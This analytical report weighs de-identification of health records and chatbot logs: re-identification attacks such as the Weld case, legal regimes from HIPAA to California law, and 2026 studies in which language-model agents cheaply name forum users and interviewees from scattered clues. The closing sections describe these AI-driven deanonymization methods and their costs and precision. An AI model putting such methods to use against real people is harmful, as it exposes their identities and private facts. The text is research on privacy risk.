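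El Emam's team used a 5% threshold for the Heritage Health Prize, the contest data that Narayanan later probed. In *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, the team reported that 0.8% of the patients remained above the threshold. If an attacker could name all of those and one in twenty of the rest, he would identify 5.8% of the 113,000 patients (0.008 + 0.992 × 0.05), or about 6,500 people. The 0.84% from the team's simulated attack corresponds to about 950 people. A reader who sees the risk described as "very small" in a certificate might not guess either number.

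The ceiling also depends on which columns the expert chooses. That choice is manageable for age, sex and ZIP code, but the Netflix study showed how it fails when an outsider might know any column. And k-anonymity measures only the number of candidates, so it would not hide a patient's liver cancer if all the other candidates had it too.

In other cases k-anonymity overstates the risk of re-identification. HHS describes a dataset with one 25-year-old man from a region where five men of that age live. An expert without population figures has to treat him as unique and delete his record, though a stranger would have only a one-in-five chance of identifying him.

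### What the published attacks hit

The main evidence that the famous attacks hit badly prepared data is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011). The researchers screened about 1,500 articles indexed up to October 2010 and kept 14 attacks in which somebody actually re-identified people. The average success rate was 26% across the 11 attacks with a reported number of starting records, and 34% for the attacks on health data. Both averages are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 5–48% and 0–74%.

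In 12 of the 14 cases the custodian had not followed a recognised standard. Massachusetts had left full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes in the hospital data that held Governor Weld's record. AOL had left its users' searches unaltered. In one of the two exceptions, researchers matched a small number of people in a sample of UK census records. In the other, the US health department had commissioned a team to attack a set of hospital records.

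That commissioned test is the defenders' best single piece of evidence. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) describes its design. A team of statisticians took about 15,000 records, de-identified under Safe Harbor, of Hispanic patients whom one hospital system had admitted between 2004 and 2009. Acting as intruders, they bought an expensive commercial database instead of a cheap voter list and looked for matches. The hospital system then checked the suspected matches against its own names. Two were correct, or 0.013% of all the records. Even under the most cautious assumptions about an intruder's knowledge, the estimated risk stayed below 0.22%.

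Population figures also support this view. According to HHS, the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents. Golle's figure is 63% when the full birth date and five-digit ZIP code are used instead.

Still, this was a single test of one hospital system and one kind of intruder. A colleague who knows roughly when a patient had an operation, and what for, would start with better information than a stranger with a marketing file. The UK study gave no clear success rate. In 2011, El Emam and colleagues called the evidence "insufficient to draw conclusions about the efficacy of de-identification methods". Three years later, *De-Identification*, El Emam and Arbuckle's reply to Narayanan and Felten, cited the same review as evidence that good practice "ensures" a very small risk, which is a stronger claim than the review supports.

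El Emam also had a commercial interest. In a *Correction* (2015), the journal added that he had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four reviewers did paid consulting on de-identification. Anyone can check their counts against the 14 papers, so these interests are no reason to doubt the counts.

The claim that de-identification works when done properly also becomes hard to test if its defenders can discount every successful attack by finding a rule that the custodian broke. El Emam and colleagues note that the Netflix data would have failed HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard because it included dates. But HIPAA was never meant for film ratings, and removing the dates would still have left the obscure films that made subscribers stand out.

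The 26% average success rate of published attacks could be too high or too low. El Emam and colleagues left out attempts that identified nobody, which raises the average, and small databases may have had too much weight in it. But the sample also misses attackers who keep quiet, such as a banker who, in an anecdote the review repeats, used loan applications to find his borrowers in a cancer registry. The reviewers calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would lower the average significantly, and 65 with a 30% rate would raise it. They had only one published result for health data prepared to a standard, so even one hidden success could change the conclusion about such data.

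### Governor Weld's hospital record

Barth-Jones also re-examined the Weld case, which had helped to shape HIPAA's rules. Weld collapsed at a college graduation on 18 May 1996, and local television replayed the video. Newspapers named the hospital that admitted him and reported that he had a stress test and went home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza.

The Cambridge voter list that Sweeney bought covered only about 55% of the city's residents. It contained one man with Weld's birth date in his ZIP code, but a man missing from the list might have shared it. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, and the chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (1 − 1/365)^173, or 62%. With 150 men it would be 66%. Barth-Jones concluded that the voter list alone gave at best a two-in-three chance of a correct match, and that the publicity made the actual identification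 possible.

Barth-Jones's figure is too low. The voter list had already ruled out the registered men, so only an unregistered man of Weld's age could have shared his birthday. Barth-Jones estimated that about 35% of the city's voting-age residents were missing from the list. If that held for 50-year-old men, about 61 were missing, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday was about 85%. Even so, many retellings of the Weld story treat the match as certain when it was only probable.

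Safe Harbor would defeat the voter-list attack today. The hospital file would give only Weld's birth year and the first three digits of his ZIP code, and about 7,300 men would share both. But Barth-Jones argues that news coverage identified Weld, and if so, blocking the voter-list match might not have protected him. Safe Harbor would reduce his admission date to a year, but it would not remove the influenza, the stress test or the single night in hospital, which are not among its 18 listed identifiers. Together with his age and sex, those details might still have identified him. HHS says that a hospital that knows of press coverage like this cannot rely on the list, so Weld's protection would have depended on someone there connecting the coverage to his record. Sweeney told Health Data Management that any unique combination of details found in both a named and a nameless dataset can link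 them, not only the demographic details that she used first and that HIPAA focuses on.

### What a few successes say about everyone else

In 2013, Sweeney used news stories on a larger scale to identify patients in hospital data from Washington State. She took 81 cases from stories containing the word "hospitalization", looked up the patients' birth dates and ZIP codes, and found the right hospital record for 35 of them, or 43%. Cavoukian and El Emam reply that the file held about 600,000 records, so the rate for the whole dataset was 0.0058%.

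Defenders of de-identification are right that the 43% rate doesn't measure the risk to a patient whose stay never made the news. But Sweeney did not try to identify the rest of the 600,000 records, so they can't be counted as failed attempts. For someone whose accident was in the local paper, 43% is a much better estimate of the risk than a rate based on all 600,000.

Cavoukian and El Emam add that Washington had met neither HIPAA standard, since it published five-digit ZIP codes and ages in months. They also cite a survey in which only three of the 33 states that released such data complied in every field. This supports their view that better methods exist, but it also gives a regulator reason to doubt that data called "de-identified" is well protected in practice. *Risks to Patient Privacy* covers a later re-identification of patients in hospital data from Maine and Vermont, and notes that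 most states follow some version of Safe Harbor.

Narayanan and Felten had compared re-identification to hacking, where breaking one copy of a program shows that every copy is vulnerable. El Emam and Arbuckle extended the point about averages, replying that re-identification is a matter of probability. If each record carries a risk of 1 in 100, an attacker who names one person cannot necessarily name the other 99, just as curing one patient does not prove that a drug cures everybody.

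This is a good description of the AOL case, in which reporters named one user out of more than 650,000, but not of the Netflix case, in which the method would have worked on the vast majority of records. A demonstration generalises if it would succeed on a record chosen at random, so researchers who publish attacks could settle much of this argument by reporting the share of records on which their attacks would succeed.

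El Emam and Arbuckle are more persuasive when they criticize Narayanan's estimate that up to 12.5% of the Heritage Health Prize patients were vulnerable. About a quarter of the patients had seven or more diagnosis codes, and someone who knew seven of their codes could single out roughly half of those patients. But few acquaintances know that many, most patients could not list many of their own codes, and an attacker who already had seven would learn little more from the file. Narayanan's commissioned attack did not name any patients.

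Later work weakened the argument from incomplete lists. In *Estimating the Success of Re-identifications in Incomplete Datasets Using Generative Models* (2019), Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye trained a statistical model on a sample of a population to learn how common each detail is and which details occur together. For any record, the model estimates the chance that nobody else in the full population has the same combination of details. Barth-Jones had made this estimate by hand for a single birthday. An attacker with such a model can tell which matches to trust without a perfect register. Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic details would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

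However, they did not identify anyone by name, and their figure assumes an attacker who knows all 15 details. Safe Harbor would make some of the most revealing ones less precise. The model removes one source of doubt about a match, but the attacker still has to find the outside data.

### The cost of withheld data

In *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, Yakowitz (2011) argues that privacy scholars focus on the risks of sharing data and largely overlook the losses from withholding it. She treats public research data as a common resource. A person who removes her record avoids a remote risk and still benefits from research on everyone else's, so each person has a reason to withdraw, and the resource shrinks. Her examples of the data's value include research suggesting that work requirements for welfare may have no effect on marriage or fertility, and a study that found no difference in cognitive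 skills between black and white babies at nine months. She also accuses government agencies of citing privacy to refuse requests for embarrassing information.

In one of Yakowitz's cases, an Illinois newspaper asked the state for patients' ZIP codes, cancer types and dates of diagnosis to find out whether certain cancers clustered in particular places. Sweeney, testifying for the state, had bought about $2,000 worth of other datasets and correctly named 18 of 20 patients. The Illinois Supreme Court still sided with the newspaper in 2006, because it thought Sweeney's success depended on her "knowledge, education and experience". Yakowitz adds that Sweeney had found the likely patients in the purchased data and used the registry only to check them. But confirming a match is very useful to an attacker, and protection that depends on scarce expertise weakens once software, such as a language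 model, can supply that expertise.

Yakowitz proposed to give agencies and firms immunity from privacy lawsuits if they take basic steps to anonymise their data, and to punish people who deliberately re-identify someone. She based this on the claim that nobody had ever improperly re-identified a research dataset, and she knew of only one re-identification of any kind that was not a demonstration. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes a case she had missed, in which a Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of drug reactions, matched a record to an obituary, and contacted the family of a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking the drug. The resulting programme warned the public about a dangerous medicine, so it is debatable whether this was an abuse. But Yakowitz concedes that careless releases are a problem, and in one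 audit of school accountability data, every state examined had made some mistake in anonymising it. Immunity in return for basic steps would give data holders like these little reason to improve.

El Emam and colleagues argue that if the law stops rewarding de-identification, custodians who still need to share data will share more of it with the names attached. This is the strongest practical argument for de-identification, and it raises a problem that PCAST left out. Asking every patient for consent is often impractical, and those who agree differ from those who refuse, which biases the research. Breaches would also do more harm, because a thief would no longer have to work out who each patient is. In the 15 months to the end of 2010, US health organisations reported 252 large breaches, which exposed the records of more than 7.8 million patients.

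### From hospital tables to free text

Defenders of de-identification concede that it works better for some kinds of data than others. Cavoukian and Castro wrote that data with very many details per person may also need tightly restricted legal agreements. ITIF accepted Narayanan and Felten's point that location data are hard to de-identify. El Emam and Arbuckle, however, maintain that good methods exist and custodians fail to use them. Cavoukian and El Emam "readily concede" that no effective method exists for genetic data.

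Doctors' notes are the health records that most resemble chat logs. A hospital that uses Safe Harbor has to remove the same identifiers from these notes, but must first find them in running prose. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that was trained on one collection of notes and found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another. Dictionary-based tools did much better but still missed 3%. A hospital may not notice what its software misses, because the people who label the notes used to score such tools can miss the same identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting* (2026) examines this problem.

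Even with every identifier removed, a medical note still describes the patient. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often that description is enough to find the right person. They took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital, removed identifiers with a standard tool, and trained a small language model to guess from the remaining text the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. They then looked up the guesses in a list of patients and chose at random among those who matched. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. Always guessing the most common values would have found the right patient 0.0091% of the time.

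Calling this rate safe does not mean accepting the exposure of more than 800,000 Americans in cities, as Jiang and colleagues infer it does. They gave their attacker the complete patient list. A list of everyone in a city would put far more people in each matching group, so a random pick would be much less likely to succeed. The rate is also below the 0.84% that El Emam's team accepted for the Heritage Health Prize, so an expert could reasonably certify it as very small.

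Another of their results is harder for defenders of Safe Harbor to answer, because removing the identifiers barely reduced the model's ability to guess a patient's borough from the notes. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 82.8 on the original notes and 78.4 on the scrubbed ones.

A recent defence of sharing de-identified clinical notes, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, points out that none of the six attacks on health data in the 2011 review involved clinical text. That is weak reassurance if outsiders have had few notes to attack. The paper also argues that researchers have described no further way to re-identify patients when a custodian prevents linking with other data and admits only legitimate analysts to a secure system. This argument is stronger, but it depends more on the access controls than on the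 editing of the notes.

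## The view that rules should target the safeguards around the data

A secure system protects patients even if their notes were poorly de-identified. In *Anonymization and Risk*, the legal scholars Ira Rubinstein and Woodrow Hartzog (2016) base a general policy on this observation. They argue that critics and defenders of de-identification have both focused on one way of sharing data, which the law professor Paul Ohm calls "release-and-forget". The custodian de-identifies a file, hands it over without conditions and never tracks it afterwards, so de-identification has to provide all the protection. Ohm thought it could not do so, while Yakowitz thought it nearly always did. Neither took much interest in the alternatives, which Ohm dismissed as slower, more complex and more expensive.

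Statistical agencies have used some of those alternatives for years. They license files to vetted researchers who sign an agreement, let them use the files at a secure site, or keep the files and only answer questions about them.

Genetics shows how a field can move from open release to controlled access. In 2008 geneticists found a way to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture of many people's. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded by moving its pooled genetic data from public databases to one with controlled access. In 2013 another team traced DNA donors by matching their Y chromosomes to genealogy databases that list surnames. NIH kept sharing data, but in 2014 it told researchers to get donors' consent even for data they would de-identify, and to explain the risk of re-identification. People who use the restricted data must agree not to identify or contact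 the donors.

Some companies have adopted similar safeguards. The retailer Overstock ran a $1 million contest much like Netflix's, but gave contestants artificial data and a secure cloud system to run their programs on. The phone company Orange released modified records of mobile-phone use to qualified researchers, who signed a contract limiting them to approved projects, and it received more than sixty entries. These cases are good evidence against Yakowitz's fear that restrictions would stifle useful research, but weaker evidence that the data were safe.

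### Judging the process instead of the result

Rubinstein and Hartzog base their approach on data security law. In the United States, regulators enforcing that law ask whether a company took reasonable steps for a business of its kind. A company can therefore break the law before any theft if its precautions are poor, and the theft of its customers' records does not automatically mean it broke the law.

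They give two reasons for treating data releases in the same way. Re-identification usually stays hidden, and the harm may surface years later or never. If the attacker combined several datasets, a court would find it hard to divide the blame among their custodians. A law that applies only after harm occurs will therefore seldom be used. A law that sets a threshold, such as the "very small" risk in HIPAA, relies on estimates that become outdated as outside data grow. But a regulator can check at any time whether a custodian assessed the risk, signed contracts and kept logs.

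They would require custodians to do four things:

- assess the data and the risk of disclosure;
- release no more than necessary;
- use de-identification, access controls or both, in proportion to the risk;
- plan for monitoring, accountability and breaches.

Which safeguards are proportionate depends on seven factors: the volume of data, its sensitivity, who receives it, what they will do with it, how the custodian has altered it, how the custodian controls access, and what the people it describes agreed to or expected. *City of Seattle Open Data Risk Assessment* describes a similar procedure for a city government, in which officials weigh a dataset's benefits and risks and then publish, restrict or withhold it.

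Their scheme puts the most weight on who receives the data. They want regulators to presume that any publicly released dataset is identifiable, even after the custodian has removed the usual identifiers, unless the custodian can show that it followed a sound process. They accept that this would end many kinds of public release. At a minimum, recipients would have to promise not to re-identify anyone, keep an audit trail and impose the same terms on anyone they share the data with.

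Rubinstein and Hartzog would leave the technical details to industry standards, because statutes are hard to amend. They also like a proposal from the computer scientist Salil Vadhan and colleagues for regulators to keep an updated list of approved combinations of data, method, consent and recipient. Companies may write undemanding standards for themselves, and Rubinstein and Hartzog want regulators to step in when that happens. Microsoft helped to fund their research, though their own proposal would restrict companies more than most US law did at the time.

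Under this approach, a custodian must still estimate how likely an attack is to choose proportionate safeguards, and Narayanan and colleagues would say that nobody can know. But a wrong estimate does much less damage if fifty vetted researchers have the file than if everyone does.

### The Federal Trade Commission's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, had already moved in this direction in 2012. Its *Recommendations for Businesses and Policymakers* set out a privacy framework for data that a company can "reasonably" link to a person or device. Data fall outside the framework if the company takes reasonable measures to de-identify them, promises publicly not to re-identify them, and bars recipients by contract from trying to.

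According to *At A Glance*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the first condition requires "a reasonable level of justified confidence" that nobody could reasonably link the data to a person or use the data to infer something about that person. This condition still tests the result, so the dispute over what de-identification achieves remains relevant. The other two conditions concern conduct. In *FTC Deserves Praise for Its De-Identification "Safe Harbor"*, Peter Swire called the test a "Goldilocks solution" because consumer groups feared new ways of linking data and companies feared privacy rules for almost everything they process.

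The framework was a set of best practices, not a legal requirement, according to LexBlog's *FTC's Privacy Report Suggests Tightening of Privacy Regime, Provides Guidance to Business* (2012). The public promise gives it some force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, describes an FTC case against Compete, a company that had falsely claimed the data it kept were anonymous. EPIC asked the agency to have Compete write a guide to good de-identification. The FTC refused, saying it does not give specific technical guidance in fields that keep changing, so companies had to take "reasonable measures" without being told what those were.

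The FTC has been much clearer about what does not work. Many companies run email addresses or phone numbers through a hash function, the kind of formula New York used on taxi licences, and call the resulting codes anonymous. FTC staff reject this in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). The same input always gives the same code, so companies can use the code to track a person for years. Someone can also recover the original by guessing, as with the taxi licences, and a computer now needs only seconds to do this for a hashed Social Security number.

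The staff cite several of the agency's complaints. Nomi tracked shoppers by hashed codes from their phones. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, allegedly knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing and learn who was seeking therapy. The fertility app Premom promised to share only "non-identifiable data" but passed on advertising identifiers that let other companies track its users.

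By this reasoning, an AI developer that replaces account names in its chat logs with permanent codes, as AOL did with its search data, should not call the logs anonymous. The FTC staff write that data are anonymous only if they "can never be associated back to a person", a far stricter standard than the 2012 test. The two can coexist because the stricter standard governs what a company may tell its customers, while the 2012 test determines which duties it has. Rubinstein and Hartzog also want companies to stop using the word "anonymous" and instead describe the precautions they have taken, which they can promise truthfully.

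Enforcement that relies on a company's promises cannot reach a company that makes none. Rubinstein and Hartzog suggest that the FTC should also treat a badly protected data release as an unfair business practice, whatever the company said about it.

### State law and the bill in Congress

States have written the FTC's conditions into statutes. The California Privacy Rights Act, which voters approved in 2020, defines deidentified information as information that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or used to infer something about her. The business holding it must also take reasonable measures to keep it deidentified, publicly commit to doing so, and bind recipients by contract. The National Law Review compares several statutory definitions and finds the same elements in most of them.

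In California, whether data legally counts as de-identified depends partly on what the holder does. A perfectly edited file does not qualify if the company signs no contracts with the people who receive it. A developer that posts chat logs for anyone to download, without terms, therefore probably fails the definition, however well it edited them. European law also considers the holder's circumstances, though it treats contracts differently.

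California goes further for patient data. *Section 1798.148* (2023) of the California Civil Code forbids any business or person to re-identify, or try to re-identify, deidentified patient information. It makes exceptions for medical care and payment, public health, research under the federal rules on human subjects, and anything the law otherwise requires. A holder may also hire someone to test its de-identification if the contract bans any other use of the re-identified records and requires their return or destruction. Since 2021, contracts to sell or license such data have had to mention the ban and limit further disclosure.

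The ban covers data that originally came from organisations subject to health-privacy or research law, according to BCLP's *AB 713*. It does not protect the logs of a chatbot company outside those laws, even when users have described their illnesses in more detail than a hospital record would.

Other California laws apply directly to AI developers. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, describes a 2024 amendment under which personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. Since January 2026, *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must state whether the datasets include personal information, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them and why. Regulators can check these public statements, although the law does not require developers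 to de-identify data well.

Congress has not passed a general privacy law. The leading proposal is the *SECURE Data Act* (2026), which Republican congressman John Joyce introduced in April. It would replace the state privacy laws with a single federal one, according to Paul Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*. Supporters at a House hearing in June counted 22 such laws, as IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports, while critics said the bill would weaken the stronger ones. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee at the end of August.

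Parts of the bill resemble what Rubinstein and Hartzog wanted. Companies that follow an approved code of conduct under independent oversight would get a rebuttable presumption that they comply, according to DLA Piper's *Comprehensive federal privacy legislation introduced* (2026). The bill is more generous to companies on de-identified data. *The SECURE Data Act*, a summary by the Coalition for Healthcare Communication, an industry group, describes such data as completely exempt if the company publicly commits not to re-identify them and binds recipients by contract. If that reading is right, the bill's data security rules would not apply to the exempt data. That would be odd for an approach modelled on data security, because a contract gives little protection if the data are easy to steal.

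### The same chat logs in three settings

Suppose a developer keeps a million conversations with its chatbot, after deleting names, email addresses and phone numbers and replacing each account name with a code. One user is a nurse who has asked, over several months, about a rare illness, her sister's divorce and a quarrel with the manager of a small clinic. The file doesn't name her, but anyone who works at the clinic could identify her from the quarrel.

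The developer could publish the file, license copies to five companies under contracts that forbid re-identification, or keep it in a secure facility where approved researchers run programs on it and take away only results that staff have checked. The nurse faces different threats in each case.

| Threat | Published openly | Licensed under contract | Queried in a secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
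| A stranger matches her messages to outside data | Anyone can try | Only licensees' staff can try, and the contract forbids it | Researchers have no copy to match |
| The clinic manager looks for her | He can search the file | He cannot, unless he works for a licensee | He cannot, unless he is an approved user |
| A recipient passes the file on | Nothing prevents it | The contract forbids it | Recipients have no file |
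| A thief wants the file | He can download it | He can rob the developer or any licensee | He has to rob the facility |
| Someone combines several answers to single her out | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Possible, unless staff limit or blur the answers |
| Someone invents a better attack | It works on every copy | The developer can end the licence but cannot be sure of deletion | The developer can tighten the rules or stop access |

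Publishing the data removes none of these threats, so privacy depends entirely on how the data is edited. Licensing keeps out most strangers and curious acquaintances. A secure facility also prevents loose copies, but the answers to researchers' queries can reveal personal information, a threat that is irrelevant in the other settings. A researcher might ask how many users mention both the clinic and the illness, and an answer of "one" would reveal the nurse's diagnosis to anyone who knew about the quarrel. Rubinstein and Hartzog cite a similar attack on Israeli official statistics, in which carefully chosen queries exposed census responses. To guard against such attacks, the facility can refuse to report small counts or add differentially private noise.

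The facility is also less useful for some research. Someone who studies how chatbots respond to distressed users may need to read whole conversations, and anyone who reads them can recognise the nurse. The nurse's privacy then depends on vetting and a signed agreement instead of the restriction on queries.

### Contracts, breaches and bans

Contracts are hard to police, and Rubinstein and Hartzog give the reason themselves. If re-identification is too well hidden for a law based on harm to work, it is also too well hidden for most licensors to notice a breach of contract. The nurse has not signed the contract and usually could not sue to enforce it. Rubinstein and Hartzog reply that recipients must keep an audit trail, and that a regulator can penalise a custodian for missing contracts or logs without first catching anyone re-identifying people. This would catch careless custodians but not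 an employee who copies the file to a laptop and searches it at home. A secure facility can make that much harder.

A contract also does not bind anyone who steals the data. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with a copy of the chat logs has a 3% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. If only the developer has a copy, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%. With five licensees there are six copies, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.97^60, or 84%. A different annual rate would change both figures, but each extra copy would still add risk.

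This counts against one of Rubinstein and Hartzog's own proposals. They favour letting custodians with stricter access rules de-identify data less thoroughly. This gives researchers richer data and is sensible while the controls hold. After a theft, though, de-identification is the only protection left, and a custodian who relied on strong contracts will have done less of it. Custodians' duties to minimise data and plan for breaches reduce this problem, but a fixed minimum level of de-identification for any copy that leaves the custodian's system would address it better.

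Bans on re-identification work best against people who do not hide what they do. Researchers publish their attacks under their own names, while a blackmailer or data broker has good reason to keep theirs secret. The privacy researcher Robert Gellman proposed making it a felony to knowingly and wilfully re-identify someone, or to try, with possible imprisonment for anyone who meant to profit or do harm. Yakowitz would punish only a person who reveals the identity to somebody else together with a fact that was not public. Her rule would spare researchers who keep their results confidential, but also an employer who re-identifies a job applicant's record to learn about her illness and rejects her without telling anyone.

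Rubinstein and Hartzog answer that any ban needs robust exemptions for security research. California's exemptions are narrower. A university team can use the research exemption if it follows the federal rules on human subjects. Anyone else who wants to test a dataset generally needs a contract with its holder, and a holder with badly protected data has little reason to offer one. California's ban has no exemption for journalism, so a Californian broadcaster might be breaking the law if it traced a drug death through patient records, as the Canadian broadcaster did through its government's database.

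A ban on re-identification still has some use because it gives a licensee's employees a clear reason to refuse if their manager asks them to put names to records, and it lets prosecutors charge anyone they find selling the results. Legislators could keep those benefits while protecting people who test a dataset without permission, as long as the testers report any flaw to the custodian and publish no names.

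## How far language models have improved re-identification

Contracts and bans deter people partly because re-identification takes effort. An employee who would need a week to put a name to one record may decide it is not worth the risk. In 2014 PCAST expected this effort to shrink as outside data grew and methods improved, but it did not say how fast either would happen. Researchers have since measured how well the newest methods can re-identify people from free text, the kind of data in chat logs. Most of their results date from 2026.

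### What older attacks could not read

The attacks on hospital data and film ratings needed data in columns that could be matched with another dataset. Sweeney matched birth dates, and Narayanan and Shmatikov's program matched ratings. Neither method could have used the nurse's messages about a quarrel with her manager, because no public file has a matching column. Somebody had to read such remarks, work out what they implied about the writer and go looking for her, as the *New York Times* reporters did with Thelma Arnold. This took too much time to be worth doing for most people.

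Current language models can read hundreds of posts, pick out clues to the writer's job, town and interests, search the web for people who fit, and compare the candidates. They can also rate their own confidence, so an attacker can discard doubtful matches. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, point out that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. They see the main change as the lower cost of finding them.

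### Naming forum users

Lermen and colleagues asked an AI agent to find the real names of 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, from descriptions of them. The agent was a language model that could take actions such as searching the web. It identified 226 users (67%) correctly, gave wrong names for 25, and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

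At $1 to $4 per person, trying to re-identify all 650,000 users in AOL's search logs would cost between $650,000 and $2.6 million. That is too much for most criminals but not for a government or a large data broker, and AI prices are falling. Someone looking for a particular neighbour would first need to guess which records might be hers, but could then check 50 of them for $50 to $200.

To check whether a name was right, the researchers needed people whose identity they already knew, so they chose Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model then removed the users' names, web addresses, account handles and similar details from the material. It left in institutions, interests and colleagues' names, which would not lead directly to the user.

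In a second test, the program received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix attack to match lists of employers, cities, schools and skills. At 99% precision, this older method found 0.1% of the accounts, or about one. A search that ranked accounts by similarity of meaning found 4.4%. Adding a model that reasoned about the top candidates raised this to 45.1%, or about 445 accounts.

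The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% shows that language models can re-identify people from a kind of data on which automated attacks hardly worked before. The older method had worked well on film ratings, but it failed here because a LinkedIn page and a set of forum comments share few exact details. The rise doesn't measure the overall progress of re-identification since 2008, and it gives no reason to think that attacks on tables have become 450 times better.

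Lermen and colleagues also split individual Reddit users' comments into two parts, treated the parts as separate accounts, and tested whether the program could match them. The table gives their main results.

| Task | People tested | Correctly matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Name a Reddit user who posts on academic topics | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Name a Reddit user who asks for career advice | 36 | 25% | 90% |
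| Find a LinkedIn member's Hacker News account | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments | 5,000 | about a third | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's film comments in two communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

Better reasoning helped, but the figure in the last row is still low because nearly half of those users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the program matched 3.1% of the users with one shared film and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

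Other researchers have linked texts by the same author without using a named profile. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, picked out anonymous reviews by the same reviewer from tens of thousands of texts with accuracy well above chance. Their method does not produce a name, but anyone who knows who wrote one of the texts can attribute the others to that person.

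### Why the real rate is probably lower

The Hacker News users in these tests had published their identity next to their posts, so they were not trying to hide. Even with their names removed, their posts are less guarded than those of someone who fears exposure. Lermen and colleagues say that the edited profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". The career-advice group gives some idea of the difference. Many of its members discussed software in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project, and the agent named only a quarter of them. The split Reddit accounts have a different bias, because both halves come from one account with one set of habits, whereas a person with an official account and a secret one may discuss different subjects on each.

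Lermen and colleagues therefore accept that their recall may be too high, but argue that their rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks, because a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary people. Even if they are right, precision would fall because there would be fewer correct guesses. If ordinary users revealed so much less that the agent correctly named 45 of the 338 instead of 226, and it still gave 25 wrong names, its precision would drop from 90% to 64%. The attacker could demand more confidence before accepting a name, but would then identify fewer people.

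Precision also falls when many of the targets are not among the candidates at all. In most of the tests, the right answer was always somewhere in the pool. Let π be the share of targets who are in the pool. Let r be the share of those whom the attack matches correctly, and w the share whom it matches to the wrong person. Let f be the share of absent targets whom it matches to anybody. Then

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f).

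When π is small, precision depends almost entirely on f, the rate at which the attack names someone for a target who has no match. Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their attack would still find 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match, and the attack would have to find nine of them while naming only one wrong person. But the researchers measured f on just 5,000 people without a match. Even if the attack had named no one for any of them, the true value of f could be as high as about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, the nine correct names would come with about 600 wrong ones.

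An attacker who searches a large file for anyone he can identify may get mostly false matches. The task is much easier if he knows that his target is in the file. False matches also do harm, because each one attributes someone else's words to a real person.

### Interviews with an answer key

Anthropic, an AI developer, has published 1,250 partly redacted interviews about how people use AI at work, and researchers soon matched names to some of the scientists interviewed. They could not be sure the names were right, because only Anthropic knows who took part. Wen and Li avoided this problem in *AGENTDOXX* (October 2026) by creating interviews for which they knew the correct names.

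The researchers started with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where members answer questions about their lives, and who had linked to at least one web page about themselves. A language model collected facts from those pages and wrote an invented interview for each person, modelled on the Anthropic interviews. About half of the facts appeared in the invented interviews, some only by implication. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty evaluators compared a sample with real interviews and correctly identified which were real 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

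Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of AI models. The top five identified the right person in 47.0 to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of those five were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so a company's misuse rules would not stop an attacker who used one.

Some models' own confidence ratings were very useful for picking out the correct names. A model could suggest several people for one interview, and across six of the strongest configurations, only 18 to 45% of all suggested names were correct. Among the names these models rated as high or very high confidence, 89 to 97% were correct, so an attacker could ignore the rest and have a short list that needed little checking. For some other models, a "high" rating was a poor guide to whether a name was correct.

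The risk also varied greatly by occupation. Counting only confident answers, the models identified 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are in public indexes and together usually match only one person, while many actors share the same film credits. As with Washington's hospital records, a single rate for the whole dataset hides these differences.

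When Wen and Li turned off web search, three open-weight models still named 15 to 28% of the interviewees from their training alone. A custodian listing the outside files an attacker might have should therefore include the model itself. Taking down a web page will not remove its contents from a model that has already been downloaded. However, these interviewees had publicised themselves, so the training data probably contained more about them than about most people.

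### The same attack on real interviews

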